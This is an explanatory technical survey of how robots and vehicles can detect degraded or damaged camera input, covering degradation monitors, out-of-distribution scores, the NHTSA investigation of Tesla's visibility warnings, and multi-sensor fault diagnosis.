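A builder can train a network to recognise dirt instead of using a fixed formula. People first have to mark the dirt in a large set of training images. The trained monitor typically divides an image into tiles and labels each one as clean, partly covered or fully covered. It can detect dirt from a single frame, and a robot with a lens washer can run it and check whether the covered area shrinks. The monitor may still overlook kinds of dirt that were absent from its training images, and if it was trained only on mud, it may not respond to a crack at all. It may also mistake a muddy floor for a muddy lens.

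Image-quality monitors are meant to cover more kinds of damage. Many predict the rating a person would give a picture, without comparing it with a clean original. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested six such scores on COCO photographs with artificial corruptions at five severities. The AUROC for telling degraded photographs from clean ones was between 0.52 and 0.58 at the mildest severity, hardly better than chance, and between 0.60 and 0.73 at the strongest. One likely reason is that everyday photographs vary widely in quality, so a mild corruption is hard to tell from an ordinary bad picture.

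Becker and colleagues propose a different monitor, which estimates whether an image is degraded and needs no examples of the detector failing. It uses features from several layers of the detector's network because slight degradation mainly affects the early layers, while severe degradation also affects the deeper ones. A small additional network condenses these features into a short vector, called an embedding, and scales it to unit length.

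The additional network learns from pairs of images. The training program applies the same random chain of degradations, such as blur, then noise, then compression, to two different clean photographs. It trains the network to give the two results similar embeddings, and to give different embeddings to images degraded by other chains. Because the two photographs share only their degradation, the network learns to ignore their content. The program also shrinks the degraded images and enlarges them again, which removes a little detail. The network must give these copies different embeddings from the images they were made from, so it learns to detect small losses.

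Finally, the program averages the embeddings of clean training images. In use, the monitor compares each new image with this average:

score = 1 − z · μ

Here z is the embedding of the new image and μ is the average embedding of clean images, both scaled to length 1. For example, with two-number embeddings and a clean average of (1, 0), an image at (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.04 and one at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.4. The builder uses the scores of clean images to set the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceed it.

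In the main experiments, this monitor runs alongside the detector and leaves it unchanged. Training both as one network would create conflicting objectives, because the monitor has to respond to blur but the detector should respond to it as little as possible.

The table compares the AUROC of the monitor and some alternatives on the corrupted COCO photographs. The test corruptions were not identical to the degradations used in training.

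| Monitor | Mildest severity | Middle severity | Strongest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' monitor, on the detector YOLOv10-m | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Distance from clean images, using the quality network ARNIQA | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| ARNIQA's own quality score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Activation histograms, an OOD method | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Confidence scores of the detector RetinaNet | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

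The two ARNIQA rows use the same network, but comparing an image with known clean images worked much better than using the network to rate the image's quality. Confidence scores were nearly useless at the mildest severity, which supports using monitors that do not depend on the detector's output.

### New content and poor image quality

Becker and colleagues argue that OOD scores, which rate how unfamiliar an input is, often respond to new content when they should respond to poor image quality. A blurred picture of a known street, for example, may keep enough of its usual statistics to pass. They cite earlier work on models that estimate how probable an image is. Such models may rate clean images of new scenes as improbable and degraded images as comparatively probable. A patrol robot with such a monitor could raise alarms throughout its first day in a new warehouse, but later raise none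 as its lens slowly misted over.

The COCO results support only part of this argument. They show that the OOD methods responded less to degradation than the new monitor did, although an AUROC of 0.86 at the strongest severity is still useful. They do not show that new content was the reason, because the clean and degraded images contained the same scenes. Part of the gap could also come from training, since the new monitor had trained on artificially degraded images, whereas OOD methods normally learn only from clean ones.

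Five other collections of road, traffic-camera and drone images tested more directly whether the new monitor ignores image content. Without retraining, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 at the lowest severity and at least 0.97 at the highest. Each figure compares clean and degraded images within one collection, so it does not show that a threshold chosen for one camera will suit another. Becker and colleagues expect that changing the camera may require a new threshold.

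The monitor did worse on pictures taken in real heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, depending on the dataset, the weather and whether training had included artificial weather. No test used a dirty or cracked lens. Most of the artificial corruptions alter the whole image, but a crack may alter only a narrow strip, so the monitor could do worse on cracks than these figures suggest.

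Becker and colleagues describe the score as a warning rather than a forecast of errors, because a detector may still work on a degraded image or fail on a clean one. Their monitor scores each frame separately, so it cannot use the simplest sign of dirt, which is that it stays in place while the scene moves.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

A US investigation into Tesla focuses on a system that monitors image conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. As part of that change, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

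The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it closed that evaluation and opened a more thorough engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the evaluation's findings, and a second NHTSA summary with the same title describes the new analysis.

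The causes under investigation are glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust. Neither summary mentions a damaged camera or a false detection. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or it gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

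The case is still relevant to damaged sensors because the robot must also recognise when an image has become too poor to use. Hardware self-tests can miss this problem, since a camera facing low sun through a clean lens has no electronic fault and its checksums, frame counter and temperature can all be normal.

Tesla began to develop an update to its degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. The analysis indicated no effect in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns extended to both the original and updated versions.

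Nine may also be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Robot operators could have the same problem, since it is hard to find the incidents a monitor missed if the logs don't record the monitor's output and the state of the image before each incident.

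On 2 July 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 requests. NHTSA asked for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor, and for the number of training images that show fog, glare or dust. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. Another request was for details of changes made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any correct detections lost as a result. With those figures, an outsider could judge whether Tesla had made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms.

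In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. Detecting glare in time does little good if the driver overlooks the alert.

Tesla says that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company also claimed that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance from glare. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the removal of radar by saying that "vision became so good that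 radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio).

Some of Tesla's public statements weaken the argument about attentive drivers. The July letter quotes posts in which Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and Tesla wrote that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these posts has less reason to expect trouble in fog. The regulator has asked Tesla whether the statements match what the system can do.

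NHTSA has also demanded the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step before the agency decides what to do.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and the company does not appear to have made them public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, describes the analysis as still under way. The driver in that crash reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed.

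## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Becker and colleagues trained their monitor on artificially degraded images, but most OOD scores need no examples of damage. A monitor computes them from the detector's output or its internal features. These scores are attractive because a single one might respond to a cracked lens, an unfamiliar object such as a clarinet, and a fault nobody anticipated.

### Scores from the detector's output

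The maximum softmax probability, which dates from 2016, is simply the largest class share:

maximum probability = max_k [ exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j) ]

Here f_k is the raw score of class k. A low maximum counts as a sign of unfamiliar input. The energy score, from 2020, uses the raw scores directly and so keeps their overall level, which softmax discards:

E = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

An input with high energy, E, counts as unfamiliar. The table lists −E, so a higher number means "more familiar" in both of the last two columns. The first two rows use the invented phone and gun scores from earlier, and the other three rows vary those scores.

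| Image of a phone | Phone | Tool | Gun | Maximum probability | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 4.17 |
| Damaged | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 3.58 |
| Damaged, all scores 10 lower | −9.5 | −9.8 | −6.5 | 0.92 | −6.42 |
| Damaged, with a more gun-like crack | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 5.02 |
| Clean, but the phone is far away | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.81 |

The maximum probability is higher for the damaged image (0.92) than for the clean one (0.84), which wrongly implies that the damaged image is more familiar. The energy score correctly ranks the damaged image as less familiar (3.58 against 4.17). Lowering all of the damaged image's raw scores by 10 also changes its energy score sharply, but leaves its maximum probability at 0.92.

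Energy fails in the last two rows. If the crack raises the raw score for "gun" to 5.0, the damaged image looks more familiar than the clean one. The distant phone, which the detector classifies correctly, looks less familiar than the phone it misclassifies as a gun. This happens because −E always lies between the best raw score and that score plus the logarithm of the number of classes (1.10 for three classes), so it mostly measures how strongly the best class matched. Damage can strengthen a match as well as weaken it.

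Real images can have the same effect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested scores of this kind on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All the scores did about as well as chance on pictures of striped surfaces, which came from outside that collection.

Rounding can also make maximum probability less reliable. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that computers often round a softmax probability just below 1 up to exactly 1, so many images tie for the highest score. When maximum probability was used to tell one large CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers from its right ones, the AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit and 0.69 with 16-bit. Robots often run their networks at 16 bits to save time. Jaeger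 and colleagues recommend converting the raw scores to 64 bits before applying softmax, or dividing them by a constant first.

### Scores from the detector's features

Other scores look at the features inside the network, usually those of the layer just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis score, from 2018, measures the distance to the nearest class centre:

D² = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

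Here z is the list of features for the new input, and μ_c is the average feature list over the training images of class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the centre for phones is (4, 1). An input at (6, 1) has D² = 2²/4 = 1. An input at (4, 2) has D² = 1²/0.25 = 4, so it counts as less familiar even though it is closer to the centre in ordinary distance.

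The nearest-neighbour score, from 2022, does without class centres. The monitor stores the features of many training images, scaled to length 1, and measures the distance from the new input to the k-th closest of them:

score = ‖z − z_(k)‖

If k is 3 and the four closest stored images lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.5. Setting k above 1 prevents a single odd training image, such as a mislabelled or blurred one, from making a bad input look familiar.

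The next table compares what the four scores need. The storage figures assume 80 classes, 512 features, 100,000 stored images and four bytes per number.

| Score | Needed from the detector | Extra storage | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Class shares | Almost none | Almost none |
| Energy | Raw scores | Almost none | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis | Features, plus labelled training images for the set-up | 1.2 MB | One matrix calculation per class |
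| Nearest neighbour | Features, plus training images for the set-up | 205 MB | A search through the stored images |

A buyer of a closed detector may get only boxes and confidence scores, which rules out every scoring method except maximum probability or something close to it. Computing time also affects the choice of method. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) timed many methods on batches of 200 images. Maximum probability added little to the classifier's running time, while nearest neighbour was among the methods that could increase it by orders of magnitude.

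*OpenOOD v1.5* is also the standard benchmark for these scores. It covers about 40 methods, all for classifiers, and counts an image as unfamiliar if it shows a class the classifier was never trained to recognize. "Near" classes are harder to tell from the familiar ones than "far" classes are. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
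| Maximum probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Nearest neighbour performs best on the small CIFAR-10 images but worse than maximum probability on the near classes of ImageNet. ASH, the best method on ImageNet that needs no retraining, scored 0.78 and 0.96 there but only 0.75 and 0.78 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, so a supplier's result on one collection is a poor guide to performance on another. None of these figures measures how well the methods detect sensor damage, because the unfamiliar images show new classes.

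### Why object detectors are harder

A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector gives one for each box. If a monitor scores each box separately and wrongly flags 1% of good boxes, an image with 20 good boxes has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Scoring each box shows which detections to distrust, but it can't help with an object the detector missed, such as a phone, because there is no box to score.

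The monitor could also score the candidate boxes that the detector discarded, but nearly all of those contain wall or floor. This brings in the background class, which creates a problem for energy. The earlier example of a blurred phone had raw scores of 1.0 for phone, 0.5 for tool, 0.4 for gun and 3.0 for background. Compare it with an ordinary piece of wall, with invented scores of −2.0 for each object class and 6.0 for background:

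| Box | −E with background | −E without background |
|---|---|---|
| Phone lost in blur | 3.26 | 1.77 |
| Piece of wall | 6.00 | −0.90 |

If the sum includes background, a phone that the detector confidently mistakes for background can look familiar. Leaving background out makes every clean wall look less familiar than the blurred phone. Mahalanobis distance has a related problem because walls, trees and shoes differ so much that a single "background" average may fit none of them. A covariance wide enough to include them all may also include an image from a cracked lens.

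Detectors that score each class separately need a different version of energy. One option is to sum log(1 + exp(f_k)) over the classes. The sum is 7.46 for the clean phone and 6.78 for the phone with the more gun-like crack, so it ranks them correctly here. If the damaged image had a raw gun score of 6.0, its sum would rise to 7.77 and the order would reverse again.

The alternative, scoring the whole image, gives a result even when the detector reports nothing, but averaging features over the image can hide local damage. If a crack changes a feature by 10 units in 2% of the image, the average changes by only 0.2. Becker and colleagues partly address this with a learned average that can give more weight to small areas showing signs of degradation.

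### Recent results on driving, farm and damaged images

A separate network can score an input without using the detector's internals. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) passed each road image through a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on broad image collections. They modelled the features of the familiar images, which were Cityscapes street scenes. Their best monitor used the image part of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, with a normalizing flow.

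A normalizing flow is a reversible network g that reshapes the features z until they follow a standard bell curve. Because the reshaping is reversible, the monitor can calculate how common the original features were:

log p(z) = log N(g(z)) + log |det J(z)|

N is the density of the bell curve, and J is the matrix of derivatives of g and corrects for how g stretches and squeezes space. An input with a low log p(z) counts as unfamiliar.

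Keser and colleagues tested semantic shift with real objects lying on roads and with objects digitally inserted into Cityscapes scenes. They tested covariate shift with conditions including simulated fog and simulated raindrops on the lens. The table gives the AUROC of their best monitor and some alternatives. GradNorm is a score computed from the network's gradients, which training uses to adjust the network.

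| Monitor | Real objects | Inserted objects | Simulated fog | Simulated raindrops on lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Flow on a network trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Flow on Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The energy score performs at chance in every column, which is surprising given its results on ImageNet. Keser and colleagues computed the scores in the first three rows inside a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Merging so many pixel scores into one number per image may have hidden the changes. The comparison shows that these scores can fail outside classification, but not that they would fail as badly in an object detector.

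The high figures also call for caution. The photographs of real objects came from different recordings than Cityscapes, so a whole-image score could partly reflect differences between the streets. The inserted objects avoid that problem, but the software that drew them may have left traces that also affected the score.

With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images, the best monitor missed none of the images with simulated drops on the lens and 5% of those with simulated lens flare. It missed 35% of the images of real rain, which was mostly in the scene rather than on the lens. Keser and colleagues suggest that the features respond more to faults at the sensor than to changes in the scene. The choice of foundation model mattered a great deal, since two versions of another model, DINOv2, missed 80% of the flare images with the same type of flow.

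*Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for farm machines that labels each camera image as safe or unsafe for automated work. On 1,592 images, some clear and others dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed, its accuracy was between 97.6% and 98.9%, or between about 18 and 38 wrong labels. Accuracy doesn't separate false alarms from misses, and the 38 errors would matter much more if they were all dirty images labelled safe. It is unclear from the abstract whether the dirt was real, so the result can't yet count as evidence from real damage.

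For object detectors, the most recent of these tests on degraded images is the 2026 comparison by Becker and colleagues on COCO photographs with artificial corruptions. Besides their own monitor, they tested standard OOD scores on the features of the detector YOLOv10-m. The AUROC for telling corrupted images from clean ones was as follows:

| Score | Mildest severity | Middle severity | Strongest severity |
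|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GRAM, which compares how features occur together | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

All three scored well below the monitor trained on degradations, which reached 0.89 to 0.97. Normalizing flows did worse here than in the driving study, with an AUROC of about 0.50 at the mildest severity and at most 0.74 at the strongest. Becker and colleagues had to compress the features heavily before modelling them, which may have removed the signs of damage. The photographs also vary far more than the similar street scenes in Cityscapes, so a small change is harder to detect.

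### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Apart from those in the rounding test, the AUROC figures for OOD scores so far measure whether a monitor can separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Whether the detector's output is right is a separate matter, which gives four combinations:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A phone in a clear image, reported as a phone | A phone in a clear image, reported as a gun |
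| Unfamiliar input | A phone behind a crack, reported as a phone | A phone behind a crack, reported as a gun |

An OOD monitor should raise an alarm for both cases in the bottom row. A failure monitor, which tries to catch wrong outputs, should raise one for both cases in the right-hand column. Suppose that 1,000 images divide like this:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 880 | 20 |
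| Unfamiliar input | 70 | 30 |

Suppose a perfect OOD monitor flags all 100 unfamiliar images. The detector gives wrong outputs on 30 of them and on 20 other images, which the monitor misses. The monitor's AUROC is 1.0 for detecting unfamiliar inputs but 0.76 for detecting wrong outputs. If the builder then makes the detector more robust, so that it errs on only 10 of the unfamiliar images, the monitor still flags all 100, and 90 of its alarms are for correct outputs.

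Researchers disagree about which of these combinations should trigger an alarm. Zhang and colleagues argue that familiar objects in altered images should count as in-distribution. They point out that people still recognize a blurred dog as a dog, and that a classifier loses the benefit of being robust if it rejects the image. By this standard, flagging a phone seen through a light crack is a false alarm.

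One test added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs to the familiar side of the ImageNet comparison. For most methods, the AUROC for detecting new classes similar to the familiar ones fell by more than 0.10. The AUROC of the maximum-probability method fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and it often flagged altered images of familiar classes as new classes. Training on altered images reduced the problem somewhat, and the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.70.

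Under this standard, a monitor could get a perfect result by raising no alarm on any of the images on the enlarged familiar side, even though the classifier was right on only 54% of them. That is acceptable if the aim is to find new kinds of object. For a robot that may report a gun behind a crack, the standard would reward the monitor for raising no alarm in some of the cases that matter most.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) takes a middle position by separating two tasks. New-class detection counts every altered image of a familiar class as in-distribution, while failure detection counts only those that the classifier labels correctly. In failure detection, the monitor is therefore not penalized for rejecting an altered image that the classifier would have mislabeled. The paper also found that all the OOD scores it tested responded to the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, regardless of which task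 they were designed for.

Jaeger and colleagues point out that many researchers promise OOD scores that catch a classifier's mistakes, but test only whether the scores can recognise outliers. People can disagree about whether a slightly blurred image is an outlier, but they can still check whether the classifier labelled it correctly. Jaeger and colleagues therefore propose judging every score by the errors that remain after the monitor removes the images it flags.

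Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the classifier's error rate on the images the monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a monitor ranks four images from most to least trusted, and the classifier's answers, in that order, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rates for the top one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. Ranking the wrong answer last would lower the average to 0.063. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, so making the classifier worse and then catching its easy mistakes doesn't improve the score.

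The table gives results for a large classifier trained on CIFAR-100, as percentages where lower is better. The maximum raw score is closely related to energy.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Ordinary photographs mixed with new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 1.4 | 6.9 | 23.8 |
| Maximum raw score | 2.4 | 7.9 | 22.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.1 | 8.3 | 21.9 |

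Scores designed for OOD detection did better on new classes, but maximum probability did better on corrupted images. Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method they tested beat simple softmax scores over the whole range of shifts.

This result can be consistent with Becker and colleagues' finding that confidence scores are nearly useless on mildly corrupted images, because the two tests measure different things. A mild corruption often leaves the answer correct, so a score that doesn't change in response fails to detect the corruption but may still separate right answers from wrong ones. The invented phone and gun scores show that maximum probability can be badly wrong about a particular damaged image. The measurements by Jaeger and colleagues suggest that, for classifiers and artificial corruptions, such cases are not common enough to make other scores better on average.

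Becker and colleagues defend OOD detection by arguing that nobody can collect labelled examples of every failure before a robot goes into service, so it is reasonable to watch for departures from normal conditions instead. Detection is also useful while the robot's outputs are still correct, because a cracked lens may cause errors when the sun moves, and the operator would want to repair it either way. The argument by Jaeger and colleagues is strongest when an alarm stops the robot, because stopping for every harmless scratch interrupts its work needlessly.

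Keser and colleagues tested whether familiarity was linked to errors by ranking images of Indian roads by their familiarity to a monitor set up on Cityscapes, then keeping only the most familiar quarter. For one segmentation network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The familiarity score therefore carried some information about errors, but the gain was small given that they discarded three quarters of the images.

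### Do the scores measure unfamiliarity at all?

Li and colleagues object to using OOD scores even to find unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes, so it need not learn what separates those classes from everything else. Feature scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, and output scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain among its labels. Both can therefore miss an unfamiliar input that produces ordinary features and a confident label.

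In one experiment, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart reached 95% accuracy. When it was then tested on dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54. Nothing in the training had required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

Familiar images can also be scored as unfamiliar when they are ambiguous. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes a classifier unsure even though they come from the same collection as its training images. Scores computed from the classifier's output separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A patrol robot's camera often captures a person, a phone and a bag together, so an uncertain class score may come from the scene rather than from a damaged lens.

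Larger networks may help, because they learn more varied features. To find the limit of this approach, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor would have. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the AUROC for separating ImageNet from the new classes of *ImageNet-OOD* stayed below 0.95, though a more flexible classifier might have found further differences. Existing scores did much worse than the linear classifier, largely because they gave weight to features irrelevant to the difference. The features that were useful for one collection of unfamiliar images also were not useful for others.

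Keser and colleagues got much better results on roads, which partly addresses this concern. Their familiar images came from one narrow setting, where an unfamiliar input is easier to recognise than among 1,000 classes of photographs. Many robots also work in a narrow setting, such as one warehouse, so the driving results are more relevant to them, at least until they move to another building.

A more accurate model of the familiar data does not necessarily make a monitor better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues show this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve around 0 for familiar images and around 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor with a perfect model of the familiar images flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A monitor that treats larger values as less familiar reaches 0.92 without an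 accurate model of the familiar images. It does better because the unfamiliar images in this example tend to have larger values, which nobody could know without some information about them.

Giving the detector such information during training has its own drawbacks. One method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. In a test by Li and colleagues, this improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. A robot trained this way could notice more new objects, such as clarinets, but recognize fewer familiar ones, such as phones, through a dirty lens.

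Another method adds an "anything else" class to the network. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. They conclude that the method works only when the "anything else" examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the monitor will later receive, which is unrealistic for new objects on a road.

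That condition is easier to meet for sensor damage than for unfamiliar objects, because a builder can list dirt, scratches, blur and flare and produce examples of each, much as Becker and colleagues did with artificial degradations. Nobody can list every object a robot might see.

Li and colleagues also identify a conflict that affects damaged sensors. The better a detector ignores slight blur, the less its output can be used to detect that blur. The deeper layers, where Pathak and colleagues found pixelation harder to detect, have the same problem. A monitor for lens damage should therefore use early layers or a separate network.

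A builder can use the removable covers described earlier to measure how well a score detects damage and how well it predicts the detector's errors. The builder labels each image for whether the cover was damaged and whether the detector's output was right, then calculates the score's AUROC for each label. A score with an AUROC of 0.95 for damage and 0.60 for errors would be useful for deciding when to clean or replace a lens, but it would be a poor reason to distrust a particular report of a gun.

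## Comparing sensors, successive frames and separate models

A familiarity score compares an image with the training data. A robot can also compare the image with other information about the same scene, such as a lidar scan, the previous frame, the output of another detector or a prediction. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The builder can use this check without knowing in advance what the damage looks like. If they agree, both may still be wrong in the same way, so these checks are less reliable when the errors are correlated.

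### Comparing two sensors

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compare the lists of objects that two sensors on a self-driving car report. A count test fails if the sensors report different numbers of objects in the area that both cover. A position test pairs each object with its nearest match and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart. A class test fails if the sensors label the objects in a pair differently.

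Which second sensor helps depends on the error:

| Second sensor | Can check a camera's report of | Usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Whether something solid is there, and how far away | Whether a small object in a hand is a phone or a gun |
| Radar | Whether a large or moving object is there, even in fog or darkness | Small objects and most classes |
| Overlapping camera | Presence, position and class | Errors caused by darkness or a misleading pose, which affect both images |

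If a crack makes the camera detect a person on an empty floor, the count test fails because the lidar has no points there. The test doesn't catch a crack that makes a phone look like a gun, since the lidar still detects somebody standing there. Of the three, only the second camera is likely to reveal the wrong label.

### Identifying the faulty sensor

A test that compares the camera with the lidar can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. Adding a radar allows three such tests, and the pattern of passes and failures, which Antonante and colleagues call the syndrome, can indicate which sensor is wrong. The simplest method in their framework looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests.

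Suppose that one person is standing in front of the robot, and that each test compares two sensors' counts:

| What is wrong | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera misses the person | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar misses the person | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar misses the person | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar both miss the person | Pass | Fail | Fail |
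| All three miss the person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Each single fault has its own pattern, so the monitor can identify it. But if mud hides the person from both the camera and the lidar, the pattern is the same as for a faulty radar. The monitor selects the explanation with fewer faults, so it identifies the radar as faulty even though only the radar is correct. If the robot then ignored its radar, it would drive towards the person.

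The framework states how many faults a system can sort out. A system is κ-diagnosable if the monitor can always identify every fault, provided that there are no more than κ of them. For tests that compare two outputs and are reliable unless both are faulty, Antonante and colleagues adopt a theorem from research on multi-processor computers. With N possible faults, a system is κ-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

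- κ is at most (N − 1)/2;
- at least κ tests cover each possible fault;
- for every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q possible faults shares tests with more than q faults outside the group.

Three sensors with one possible fault each can identify one fault. Here N = 3, so κ can be at most 1, and two tests cover each sensor. For q = 0, each group contains one sensor, which shares tests with two others, so the last condition also holds. Two sensors can't identify a fault, because (2 − 1)/2 is less than 1. Identifying two faults takes five sensors, because with four, two sensors that share an error could disagree with two that are right.

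The guarantee also depends on how reliable the tests are. For the driving system that Antonante and colleagues studied, it covers up to five simultaneous faults if every test catches every fault in the outputs it compares. It covers three if a test can miss faults only when both outputs are faulty, and none if a test might pass whenever any fault is present. The paper describes this last kind of test as the easiest to build.

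A probabilistic version allows for tests that make mistakes:

P(pass) = Π_i (1 − d_i)^f_i · (1 − a_i)^(1 − f_i)

Here f_i is 1 if fault i is present and 0 if not, d_i is the probability that the test detects it, and a_i is the probability of a false alarm. If d is 0.9 and a is 0.05 for both sensors, the test passes with a probability of 0.90 when neither is faulty, 0.095 when one is and 0.01 when both are. Under this formula, two faults are therefore easier to notice than one. This is wrong when mud hides the same person from both sensors, because the test is then likely to pass.

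### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested the framework in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's camera, lidar and radar programs and the program that merges their results each produced a list of objects, and 18 tests compared these lists in pairs. The sensors were undamaged, but the scenes were difficult and included an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck.

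| Method | Accuracy in identifying faults | Accuracy in noticing that a fault exists |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame whichever source has the lower reliability ranking | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame both sources | 84.9% | 89.1% |

Choosing the most probable explanation identified faults best, but it beat a fixed ranking of the sources by less than one point. It was worse at detecting faults because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Its recall was only about 67%, and its precision about 85%. If a robot has to slow down no matter which sensor is at fault, it may therefore do better to react to any failed test and leave the identification to the technician who repairs it.

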